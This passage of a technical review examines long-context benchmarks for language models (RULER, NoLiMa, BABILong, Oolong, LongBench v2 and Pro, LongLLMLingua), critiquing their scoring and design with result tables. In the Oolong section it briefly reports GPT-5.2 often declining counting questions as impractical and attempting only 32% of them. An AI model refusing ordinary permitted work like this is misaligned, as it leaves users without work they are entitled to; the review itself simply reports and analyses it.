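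Hsieh and colleagues analyzed the errors of Yi-34B, an open model with a 200,000-token context window. At 256,000 tokens, its retrieval accuracy fell by about 40 points when other magic numbers filled the whole prompt. Asking for eight numbers instead of one lowered accuracy by about 15 points. On the question-answering tasks, its accuracy approached what it scored without any context as the number of paragraphs grew. On one of the word-counting tasks, over 80% of its output at 128,000 tokens was copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt.

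### NoLiMa: evidence that shares no words with the question

In RULER's retrieval tasks, the question repeats the wording of the evidence, so a model can find the right sentence by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) uses evidence that shares almost no words with the question. In one example, the evidence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. The filler is text from books, filtered to remove passages that might mislead the model or happen to answer the question.

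NoLiMa sets a separate threshold for each model at 85% of its base score, which is its accuracy on very short contexts. GPT-4o's base score was 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length, the longest tested context at which it stayed above the threshold, was 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Base score | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Effective length |
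|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 16K |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 8K |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 4K |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 97.3 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 2K |

GPT-4.1 accepts a million tokens, but by this measure it could use only 16,000 of them. When Modarressi and colleagues added a distractor sentence that used the question's key word without answering the question, accuracy fell further.

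In their experiments on position numbers, Zhang and colleagues ran the same small models on NoLiMa and on one of RULER's question-answering tasks. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on the RULER task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2% to 75.4% on the RULER task and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa. How well a model seems to handle 32,000 tokens therefore depends heavily on the test.

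NoLiMa also tests general knowledge, as Chroma objected, since a model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is will fail at any prompt length. Dividing by the base score corrects for much of this. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes an extension of the test to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens. Models have to cite the needle as well as answer the question, which helps separate lucky guesses from answers based on the evidence. Some items add a second needle that either agrees with common knowledge or contradicts it.

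### BABILong: facts scattered through books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of 20 simple reasoning tasks from an older benchmark through old books. In one item, Mary gets the milk in one sentence and travels to the hallway in a later one, and the question is where the milk is. The model has to find both sentences, put them in order and conclude that the milk is in the hallway.

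Each BABILong item contains distractors, such as sentences about other people's movements. Their number stays the same as the prompt grows, because only book text is added. BABILong therefore comes closer than most tests to measuring the effect of irrelevant text alone.

Kuratov and colleagues call accuracy above 85% satisfactory. On questions that depend on one fact, most of the models they tested reached this only in prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B reached it in prompts of up to 16,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in prompts of up to 64,000. Kuratov and colleagues concluded from results like these that popular models used only 10% to 20% of their context.

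That conclusion applies best to the one-fact questions. With no book text, median accuracy was 99% on questions that depend on one fact, 64% on two facts and 38% on three. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85% on two-fact questions without filler, and no model did with it. For most models, failures on two- and three-fact questions therefore reflect difficulty with the reasoning more than with the length.

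Very small models can solve BABILong after training on it. Recurrent models with 137 million parameters, which read a text in pieces and carry a memory forward, kept working at up to 50 million tokens. But the benchmark's facts use so few names and objects that a trained model can learn to recognize them by their vocabulary. Arjmandi extracted every fact with a search pattern built from four names, six places, three objects and a few verbs. A trained model's success on BABILong is therefore weak evidence that it can read a long report.

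### MRCR and GraphWalks: filler made of distractors

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) hides the evidence among similar texts. Each prompt is a long conversation in which a user asks for short texts, and several of the requests are identical. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) reproduces an item in which the user repeatedly asks for a riddle about cars, with other requests in between, such as one for a formal letter about erasers. In the final message, the user asks for the sixth riddle about cars, with the code "dejbsyVpvK" in front of it.

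The letter about erasers is easy to rule out, but the other riddles match the request in everything except their place in the order. The model has to keep count of them, so they are distractors and part of the evidence at the same time. A reply without the code scores zero. Otherwise the score is

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ characters in both texts

A perfect copy scores 1, but a copy of the wrong riddle usually scores above 0, because two riddles about cars share some strings of letters. A low average score therefore isn't the share of items that a model got right.

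GraphWalks gives the model a list of links between points and asks which points it reaches after a given number of steps from a starting point. A small invented example has these links, in this order:

- C to D
- A to B
- F to G
- A to C
- B to E

Two steps from A lead to D (through C) and E (through B). The link from F to G has the same form as the others but can't be reached from A, so it is a distractor. The link from C to D matters, but a reader going through the list once can't know this until the link from A to C appears three lines later. Mai and Attia consider GraphWalks hard because a single pass through the text isn't enough. GraphWalks computes an F1 score on the set of points in the answer, so a model gets partial credit for finding some of them.

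### Oolong: every line counts

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) object in *Oolong* that in most long-context tests the answer depends on a small part of the text and the rest is noise. The synthetic part of their two-part benchmark uses short, easily classified texts, each with a date and a user ID. Questions ask, for example, which label is the most common, how many texts have a certain label or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. Nearly every line is evidence rather than filler. The prompts range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

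For questions about numbers, the score falls with the size of the error:

score = 0.75^|right number − model's number|

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06.

Scores fall steeply with length even though the prompts contain no irrelevant text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9% at 8,000 tokens and 62.4% at 128,000, where most models scored below 50%. To find out whether the models misclassified the texts, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each one. This raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty is in finding and counting the relevant lines. Chen and colleagues found that scores also fell steeply when models had to count hundreds of items.

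Some of the decline comes from models that never answer. At 256,000 tokens, 64% of the synthetic questions made Gemini 2.5 Pro reach its output limit before it finished reasoning, and 45% did the same to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 often declined the task as impractical. It attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, a retrieval test, so a model that is good at retrieval can still do poorly at counting.

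The other part of Oolong has questions about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*. The transcripts contain plenty of chatter that is irrelevant to a given question, but many models scored about the same on both parts at the same length. This suggests that information density matters less than length and the amount of work, but the two parts differ in too many other ways to be sure.

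### Do scores on artificial tasks predict anything else?

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether RULER scores predict performance on realistic tasks. HELMET, a 2024 benchmark, combines artificial tasks with more realistic ones, such as ranking passages by relevance and writing answers with citations. It tested 59 models and found that scores on artificial tasks like the needle test did not reliably predict scores on the realistic ones. At 128,000 tokens, almost all the leading models compared had nearly perfect needle scores, so the test could no longer rank them. Scores on different kinds of realistic task also correlated weakly with one another, so one realistic task can't stand in for the rest.

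HELMET also found that RULER ranked the Llama 3.1 models in an unexpected order. In RULER's own results, for example, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 77.0% at 128,000 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 66.6%, although the larger model scored higher at every shorter length.

Another concern is that some long-context scores mostly reflect general ability. Kuratov and colleagues compared models' long-context scores with their scores on MMLU, whose questions are short. RULER averages had a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU. BABILong's correlation was 0.44 at similar lengths, and it was highest when there was no book text. They interpret this as a sign that BABILong better detects differences in how models handle length, but a low correlation could also come from noise or from the narrowness of the tasks.

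Mai and Attia's results support the same conclusion. In September 2025 they ran 11 models on 100 items from each of five existing tasks, to get comparable scores for different companies' models. Two tasks came from RULER, one was MRCR, and two came from ∞Bench, which uses whole novels. They limited inputs to 128,000 tokens but counted tokens by splitting at spaces, so the longest inputs had roughly 170,000 tokens by the usual count. The table shows scores for six of the models, in percent.

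| Model | RULER, SQuAD | RULER, HotpotQA | Novel, multiple choice | Novel, summary | MRCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88 | 70 | 97 | 17.4 | 21.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 55 | 87 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 52.7 |
| Palmyra X5 | 78 | 57 | 87 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78 | 55 | 89 | 16.1 | 21.5 | 51.9 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 71 | 57 | 92 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 50.0 |
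| GPT-4.1 nano | 56 | 41 | 72 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 39.5 |

The models ranked almost the same as on the same group's leaderboard of general ability (a rank correlation of 0.90). All 11 models did worse on HotpotQA's multi-document questions than on SQuAD. This is consistent with the losses Dhara and Sheth measured, but without scores on short prompts it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to length.

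The mean depends mainly on the three short-answer tasks. Summary scores range only from 11.0 to 17.6, because ROUGE-L scores are low even for good summaries if they are worded differently from the reference, and the best MRCR score was 25.6. With only 100 items per task, the order of the middle models could easily change if the test were repeated.

### Which tests are near saturation

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 94% on RULER at every length in 2024, so RULER's average could already barely separate the best models. BABILong's easier tasks have now nearly reached that point too. Arjmandi ran four newer models on BABILong's first three tasks, with up to 32,000 tokens of text, and on 50 GraphWalks items, with up to 200,000 tokens. The table shows the average of two runs on the full prompts, in percent.

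| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | 19.6 | 32.9 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| GraphWalks | 56.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 66.5 |

GPT-5.5 scores close to the maximum on BABILong at these lengths, but its lead over the Claude models may be partly due to the settings. It could use up to 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer, while the Claude models had 256 and got credit only if the first line of the reply was exactly right. These results don't show how GPT-5.5 would do with a million tokens of book text, a length for which BABILong has ready-made items.

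The GraphWalks scores seem to reflect a different kind of ceiling. Three models from two companies scored between 66% and 70% on the same 50 items, and removing the irrelevant links hardly changed their scores, which suggests that distractors did not cause the losses. The limit may come from the search itself, from a 4,096-token output cap, or from some items that the scoring program marks as wrong whatever the model answers.

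Scores on MRCR have probably risen the most. The best score in Mai and Attia's comparison was 25.6%, but Bertsch and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's later results on it as very strong.

### StateBench: values that change

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *StateBench* on 3 November 2026. It tests state tracking, which means keeping up with facts that change during a text. Each item is a sequence of assignments to variables and comes in four versions, with the same variables in the same places.

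| Level | Example | Lines that decide the value of x |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | x is set to 4 and never changes | The only line that sets x |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, and later x = 2 | The last line that sets x |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 | Every update of x |
| General finite | x = y, or x and y swap values | Updates of x and of any variable whose value ended up in x |

The first level is a needle test. At the second, the prompt still contains old values of x that contradict the current one, much like stale file contents in a coding agent's context. At the third and fourth levels, an old line may be evidence, and missing one step can make the final answer wrong. The text around the answer is therefore a distractor at one level and evidence at another, even though the prompts look almost the same.

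Ai2 tested open models whose training data it knew, including the seven-billion-parameter models Olmo 3, a standard transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, which adds layers that carry a running memory forward. Almost all the models did well at the first level, lost accuracy at the second as prompts grew, and did no better than chance at the fourth. None had seen more than 64,000 tokens at once in training, and Ai2 tested most of them on inputs well beyond that, so unfamiliar length may explain part of the loss at the second level. Training directly on the tasks helped the models with a running memory handle much longer inputs than the transformers could.

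Ai2 found that four current commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) still break down on the harder levels as inputs get longer. These levels are more like Oolong than the needle test because a model has to use many lines instead of finding one.

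## LongBench v2 and LongBench Pro

Tests with planted evidence let researchers control length, but their tasks are artificial. Two successors to LongBench use real documents. Yushi Bai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, who made the original LongBench, released LongBench v2 in December 2024 and published it at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2025. A different group released LongBench Pro in January 2026.

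Bai and colleagues criticized existing benchmarks, including their own, because models could answer many of the questions by finding a sentence and copying it, many tasks were synthetic, and scores based on word overlap, such as F1 and ROUGE, were unreliable. Their new test, LongBench v2, has 503 four-option multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words.

| Category | Questions | Median length in words | Example of a question | Human accuracy |
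|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single document | 175 | 51,000 | Who is the murderer in a detective novel? | 55% |
| Several documents | 125 | 34,000 | How did companies' research spending change over ten years? | 36% |
| Learning from a long text | 81 | 71,000 | What does a sentence in Kalamang, a rare language, mean, given a vocabulary book? | 63% |
| Dialogue history | 39 | 25,000 | Which AI agent was the most selfish in the fourth round of a game? | 79% |
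| Code repository | 50 | 167,000 | How should a programmer change the code to support another data format? | 44% |
| Structured data | 33 | 49,000 | Which entertainment industry grew most from 2021 to 2023? | 73% |

The original LongBench lengthened many of its items with distracting passages. The guidelines for v2 ruled out irrelevant documents in multi-document questions, which leaves only the irrelevant text that a novel or report itself contains. Bai and colleagues group the results by length, difficulty and category, not by the share of the text that is evidence, so a low score on v2 doesn't show that irrelevant text was the cause.

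### Writing and filtering the questions

The 97 question writers held or were studying for degrees at top universities. They uploaded documents they had read or used, then wrote a question, four options, the right answer and the evidence for it. They were instructed to avoid questions that relied on simple retrieval, counting large numbers of things, specialist knowledge or deliberate tricks.

Three fast models (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) then tried each question. If all three got it right, the writer had to make it harder. Otherwise it went to one of 24 human reviewers, who could search the documents. If the reviewer solved it within three minutes, it also went back to its writer. Writers earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, plus up to 50 for a long document and 50 for a hard question. The set cost 100,000 yuan and took more than two months. In a final check of 70 questions,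 Bai and colleagues found 68 completely correct, and for 67 they could not find the answer by searching the web for 15 minutes.

GPT-4o-mini got 29.3% of the questions right, only slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing, and Bai and colleagues list it among the small models that do poorly on long, difficult texts. But they had removed every question that GPT-4o-mini and the two GLM models all answered correctly, so its score would probably have been higher on an unfiltered set.

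### The human baseline

The human baseline of 53.7% comes from the reviewers' attempts. They could give up after 15 minutes, and did so on 8% of the questions. Reading a text of median length (54,000 words) at 250 words a minute would take more than three and a half hours, so reviewers had to rely on searching. The baseline reflects what an educated person can find in 15 minutes, which is much less than a careful reader could. The three-minute rule lowered the baseline further by removing the questions that people found easiest.

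Bai and colleagues also divided the questions into 192 easy and 311 hard. Reviewers scored 100% on the easy questions because the easy set contains only questions they solved within ten minutes. On the hard questions they scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing. A model can therefore beat the human baseline without understanding the texts better than a person would.

### The first results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 17 models in the first evaluation. The last three columns are for direct answers, without a prompt to reason step by step.

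| | Direct answer | Step by step | Under 32,000 words | 32,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 57.7 | 56.2 | 62.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 50.1 | 51.2 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 40.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 46.7 | 46.1 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4 | 38.8 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6 | 36.2 | 41.1 | 27.4 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.3 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 26.2 |
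| Human reviewers | 53.7 | | 47.2 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Prompting the open models to reason step by step raised their scores by 3.4 points on average. Without such a prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before every answer, scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning still helps some newer models on long texts. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test on online discussion threads, it raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 60.0% to 66.7% and that of GPT-5 from 58.3% to 60.8%.

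Scores don't fall steadily with length, and the reviewers did best on texts of medium length. As in the original LongBench, the mix of tasks differs between length groups, so Bai and colleagues recommend comparing models within a group rather than one model across groups.

Bai and colleagues again removed the middle of texts that were too long for a model. A text of 128,000 words has about 170,000 tokens, so a model with a 128,000-token window received at most about three-quarters of any text in the longest group.

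GPT-4o scored 33.1% without the texts and 50.1% with them. Llama 3.1 8B gained only about four points from reading tens of thousands of words, rising from 25.8% to 30.0%. GPT-4o's highest score without the texts was 40.0%, on single-document questions, where it scored 48.6% with them. Bai and colleagues think that models may have seen some of these documents in training, though wording that gives away the answer could also raise scores without the texts.

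### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The newest entries on the official *LongBench v2* leaderboard date from July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 63.3%. On texts over 128,000 words it scored 71.0%, and the next best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 59.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a million tokens, so long texts need less truncation, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same window and scored only 55.7% on these texts.

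SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent scores, from August 2026, for the company's own model and three other open ones. SK Telecom also found that 87 of the 503 items contain Chinese characters, in foreign passages, code comments and glossaries, although Bai and colleagues describe the test as English. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without these items.

| Model | All 503 items | Without the 87 | Over 128,000 words, all items | Over 128,000 words, without the 87 |
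|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.6 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 56.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 56.2 |
| A.X K2 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 56.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4 | 61.3 | 54.6 | 53.8 |

Removing the items moved A.X K2 from third place to second. SK Telecom reports this more favorable comparison in the main text and the results on the full set in an appendix. Both rankings are weak evidence, because each model ran only once and the standard error of a score near 64% on 503 questions is about two points. Category scores are even less reliable. For example, only 30 code questions remain after the filter, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

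The best score in these results has risen by only about seven points since o1-preview. That probably understates progress, because the leaderboard lacks the leading commercial models of 2026 and developers rarely report scores on the test. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the published results for four flagship models and found a v2 score for only one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose base version scored 51.5%.

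### LongBench Pro and the context requirement

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, built a larger test with a more even design. It has 25 tasks, two languages (English and Chinese) and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five items for each combination:

25 tasks × 2 languages × 6 lengths × 5 items = 1,500 items

LongBench Pro uses real documents, including novels, laws, news, tables and code. Every length has the same mix of tasks and languages, so unlike in v2, a drop in scores on longer texts can't come from a change in that mix. It could still come from harder questions, because each length has its own documents.

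Each task also has a context requirement label, which is "partial" if the answer depends on one place in the text and "full" if it depends on many. One partial task uses a film script about thieves who enter people's dreams. The question names the scene, on pages 2 to 4, and asks why a dreamer's thoughts are easy to steal. The model needs only that scene to find the answer, which is that the dreamer's conscious defences are lowered. One full task is to list every misspelled word in a text, which requires checking all of it. Of the 25 tasks, 14 are full and 11 are partial.

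In a task labeled "partial", information density falls as the document gets longer, while in one labeled "full", the amount of text the model has to use grows with the document. The label has only these two values, so it doesn't give the actual share of evidence. It also seems to be wrong in at least one published example. The example question for "Multi-Doc Integration QA", a task labeled "full", asks what a conversation among passengers on a coach reveals about a certain Mr. Torrington, and a model could apparently answer it from that conversation alone.

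### Results for 46 models

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and averaged the scores, which range from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. The scores by language are for runs in which the models reasoned before answering, which Chen and colleagues call "thinking".

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 73.4 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
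| GPT-5 | | 72.6 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1 | 69.9 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.7 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 45.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40.1 | 40.7 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 14.7 |

Thinking raised the scores of models trained to reason by about 10 to 16 points, but did little for older models that were only prompted to think step by step. With thinking, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B scored 40.8, slightly more than the 40.3 that Qwen3-32B scored without it. Output limits may explain a small part of the gains, since models had 1,000 tokens for an answer without thinking and 8,000 or 32,000 with it. The gap between English and Chinese scores was generally smaller in stronger models.

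Most models scored lower on longer texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. For many of the others, the decline again reflects the effects of both length and missing text. Chen and colleagues limited the input to 120,000 tokens for 28 of the 46 models, which therefore saw less than half of each 256,000-token document.

Seeing more of the text didn't always help. GLM-4.6 accepts 198,000 tokens. When Chen and colleagues gave it up to 190,000 tokens with thinking turned off, it scored 2.6 on the longest texts because its output became unstable. With a limit of 120,000 tokens, it scored 34.1 on the same texts. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it scored about 54 with either limit.

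Chen and colleagues conclude from Gemini's results that making texts longer, up to 256,000 tokens, no longer challenges the best models, and that the remaining difficulty is in relating distant parts of a text. This is too strong as a general claim, because it rests on one model and on tasks that mostly involve reading a document once. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, 34.0% at 128,000 and 14.7% at 256,000.

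*LEAPS* (2026) found that simple recall had become too easy to separate models, but tracking changing facts still separated them. It reports scores in standard deviations above the average for 30 models at six lengths. On tracking changing facts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 2.07 at the shortest length to 1.28 at the longest. Rankings also depend on length. In *ATLAS* (2026), which compares 26 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at 128,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 led at a million.

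Models did 7.3 to 10.8 points worse on full tasks than on partial ones. If low evidence density were the main obstacle, they should do worse on partial tasks, whose evidence is a small passage in a long text. The result agrees with Oolong, where scores fell steeply although nearly every line was evidence. But full and partial tasks differ in what they require and often in their metrics, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of evidence.

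### Questions drafted by the models under test

Writing questions about a text of 256,000 tokens takes people a long time, so Chen and colleagues had models draft them. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B) proposed questions with answers, explanations and solutions. Human annotators checked these and corrected or discarded them, and an expert reviewed each one they kept. Annotators normally kept a question only if at least one of the five models got it wrong.

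The same five models then took the test and scored near the top. Having written the drafts might help them, because a model may find its own kind of question easier or repeat the mistakes in an answer it wrote. Chen and colleagues don't report each model's scores on its own questions, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

The filter has the opposite effect, lowering the scores of the five models used in it. Suppose that each would answer 80% of the draft questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. All five would be right on about 33% of the questions, which the annotators would discard. Each model would then score only about 70% on the rest, while a sixth model of equal ability that wasn't used in the filter would still score 80%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual drop is probably smaller.

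The difficulty labels have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues divided 15 of the models into strong, middling and weak groups of five. Each item gets the first label that fits: Extreme if at most one strong model answers it correctly, Hard if at most one middling model does, Moderate if at most one weak model does, and Easy otherwise.

The five strong models also drafted the questions. Chen and colleagues write that the Extreme items reveal the true gap between models, but these items are by definition the ones that nearly all the strong models failed, so a strong model's low score on them is partly built in. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not in the group, scored lower overall than Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but higher than both on Extreme items. Thinking raised Claude's score by 15.4 points on Easy items but by only 4.1 on Extreme ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of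 diminishing returns, but the way the Extreme items were selected may explain part of the difference.

Chen and colleagues audited 300 items and found that 97.3% had fully correct answers and 99.3% had the right labels for language, length, task and context requirement. If the rate holds for the whole set, about 40 of the 1,500 answers contain an error. The flaws in the sample changed the overall score by 0.96 points, slightly more than the 0.81-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

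In another check, three experts rated questions about 50 documents on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions written by models and people together averaged 0.96, those written by people alone 0.95 and those written by models alone 0.90. Human review evidently improves the questions, but the 0.01 gap between the first two scores is too small to show that drafting by models does too.

The audit doesn't show whether models need the documents. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to reject questions that depend on outside information, but they report no scores for models answering without the text. *XL-DocBench* (2026), another test built from model-drafted questions, gives some reason for concern. It kept 1,519 of 3,550 drafts, and the most common reason for rejection was that a model could infer the answer without the document. The drafts also overstated how much of the document mattered, listing an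 average of 9.1 pages of evidence per question where human annotators marked 2.3. If the drafts for LongBench Pro did the same, some tasks labelled "full" may need less of the text than the label suggests, unless annotators corrected this.

### What multiple choice and free answers hide

Multiple choice removes the main weakness of the original LongBench, since a correct answer can't lose points for its wording. But a letter doesn't show how the model chose it. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Then

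score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4, so *k* = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

By this estimate, Qwen3.5, which scored 64.6% on v2, knew the answers to about 53% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 30.0%, knew about 7%. Both estimates are rough, because a model can often rule out one or two options. The options also tell it what to look for, so choosing between four named suspects in a detective novel is easier than naming the murderer unaided. *LongSocialBench* checks for this by having models answer in their own words and comparing the content of each reply with the right option.

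LongBench Pro uses multiple choice for only four of its 25 tasks. The others require a list, an order, a number, a summary or some other text, so a lucky guess is less likely. However, partial credit makes the average score harder to interpret. On ordering tasks, the score is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. If the right order is A, B, C, D, E and the model writes A, B, C, E, D, nine of the ten pairs are right and it scores 0.9. A random order scores 0.5 on average, twice the expected score from guessing on a question with four options.

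Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 73.4 is therefore not the percentage of items it got right. It averaged 50.8 on the Extreme items, but gave a completely correct answer in at least one of three tries on only 10.7% of them. Summaries can also score too high, because half of a summary's score is ROUGE-L, which hardly penalizes a reversed fact. The other half measures similarity of meaning.

Free-form answers can also lose credit unfairly. If the reference answer lists three violations of a contract and the model correctly finds a fourth, the fourth counts as an error in the F1 score. In the comparison on 50 documents, the questions written by people alone were rated lowest for answer correctness, because the writers had left out parts of the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore had annotators check each reference answer for missing parts by comparing it with the replies of five models.

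## Removing text from the prompt by retrieval or compression

If irrelevant text in a prompt lowers accuracy, removing it should restore accuracy. Developers do this by retrieving only a few passages or by compressing the prompt, which may mean cutting single words or replacing passages with a summary. Both methods can test whether accuracy depends on information density, but they rarely isolate its effect, because they usually remove some evidence along with the irrelevant text. A score can therefore fall after compression even if the irrelevant text was harmful. It can also rise for other reasons, such as a better order of passages.

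### How LongLLMLingua works

LongLLMLingua, which Jiang and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a small language model to select the text that a larger one receives. In most of their experiments, the small model was Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions.

The method starts by scoring each document by how well it predicts the question. The small model reads the document, then assigns a probability to each token of the question and of a fixed sentence saying that the documents contain the answer. The score is the average of the logarithms:

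document score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A passage about the first Nobel Prize in Physics makes a question about its winner easier to predict, so it scores higher than a passage about something else. The program keeps only the highest-scoring documents. (The minus sign in front of Jiang and colleagues' formula would give the best document the lowest score, but they describe keeping the documents with the highest.)

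If documents are scored by how well the question predicts them, the score depends mostly on text that has nothing to do with the question, because such text usually makes up most of a document. When Jiang and colleagues scored documents this way, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 17 to 21 points.

Next, the program removes single tokens from the remaining documents, using a measure called contrastive perplexity:

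token score = log p(token, given the question and the earlier text) − log p(token, given the earlier text)

Suppose the name "Röntgen" has a probability of 0.02 from the earlier text alone and 0.2 when the question comes first. Its score is log(0.2/0.02), or about 2.3. An unusual word in an unrelated passage might have a probability of 0.001 either way, so it scores 0 and will probably be removed. LLMLingua, an earlier method by the same group, kept the tokens that were hardest to predict, so it would have kept the unusual word.

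The program also puts the best-scoring documents first and lets them keep more of their tokens. After the larger model has answered, the program repairs names that compression damaged. For example, compression can turn "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" into "Wilhelmgen", which the larger model then copies into its answer. The program looks up the copied string in the compressed prompt, finds the shortest stretch of the original text that contains the same tokens in the same order, and replaces the string with that stretch.

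Suppose that a prompt has an instruction of 80 tokens, a question of 20 and 20 documents of 150 tokens each, which makes 3,100 tokens, and that the target is 800. With the settings that Jiang and colleagues used, the budget works out as follows:

1. The program keeps whole documents until the prompt is twice the target, or 1,600 tokens. The instruction and question take up 100, so ten documents remain.
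2. The instruction keeps 85% of its tokens (68) and the question 90% (18). That leaves 714 tokens for the documents, which is 47.6% of their 1,500.
3. Each document's share depends on its rank *I*, counted from 0, among the *K* documents that remain:

share kept = 47.6% + 30% × (1 − 2*I* ÷ *K*)

The top-ranked document keeps 116 of its tokens (77.6%) and the tenth keeps 35 (23.6%). Because the ranks start at 0, the ten documents together keep 45 tokens more than the budget.

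If the evidence is a single document, it makes up 4.8% of the original prompt. If that document ranks first, its remaining tokens make up about 14% of the compressed prompt. If it ranks eleventh or lower, the program drops it, leaving no evidence in the compressed prompt.

### LongLLMLingua's results on models of 2023

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the NaturalQuestions test from *Lost in the Middle*, in which one of 20 passages contains the answer. The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in percent by the answer's position in the original prompt.

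| Prompt | Tokens | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,946 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| Whole passages removed | 807 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| LongLLMLingua, passages in original order | 748 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| LLMLingua | 775 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

LongLLMLingua scored 75.5 when the passages were also reordered. The paper's headline gain of 21.4% is the difference in points between this score and the 54.1 for the original prompt with the answer in the tenth passage.

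That gain reflects the answer's position more than the prompt's density. When the answer already came first, removing three-quarters of the prompt changed accuracy from 75.7% to 75.0%. Compression raised accuracy at the other positions only to the level of the best one. LLMLingua, which compresses without regard to the question, produced prompts on which GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it reached with no passages.

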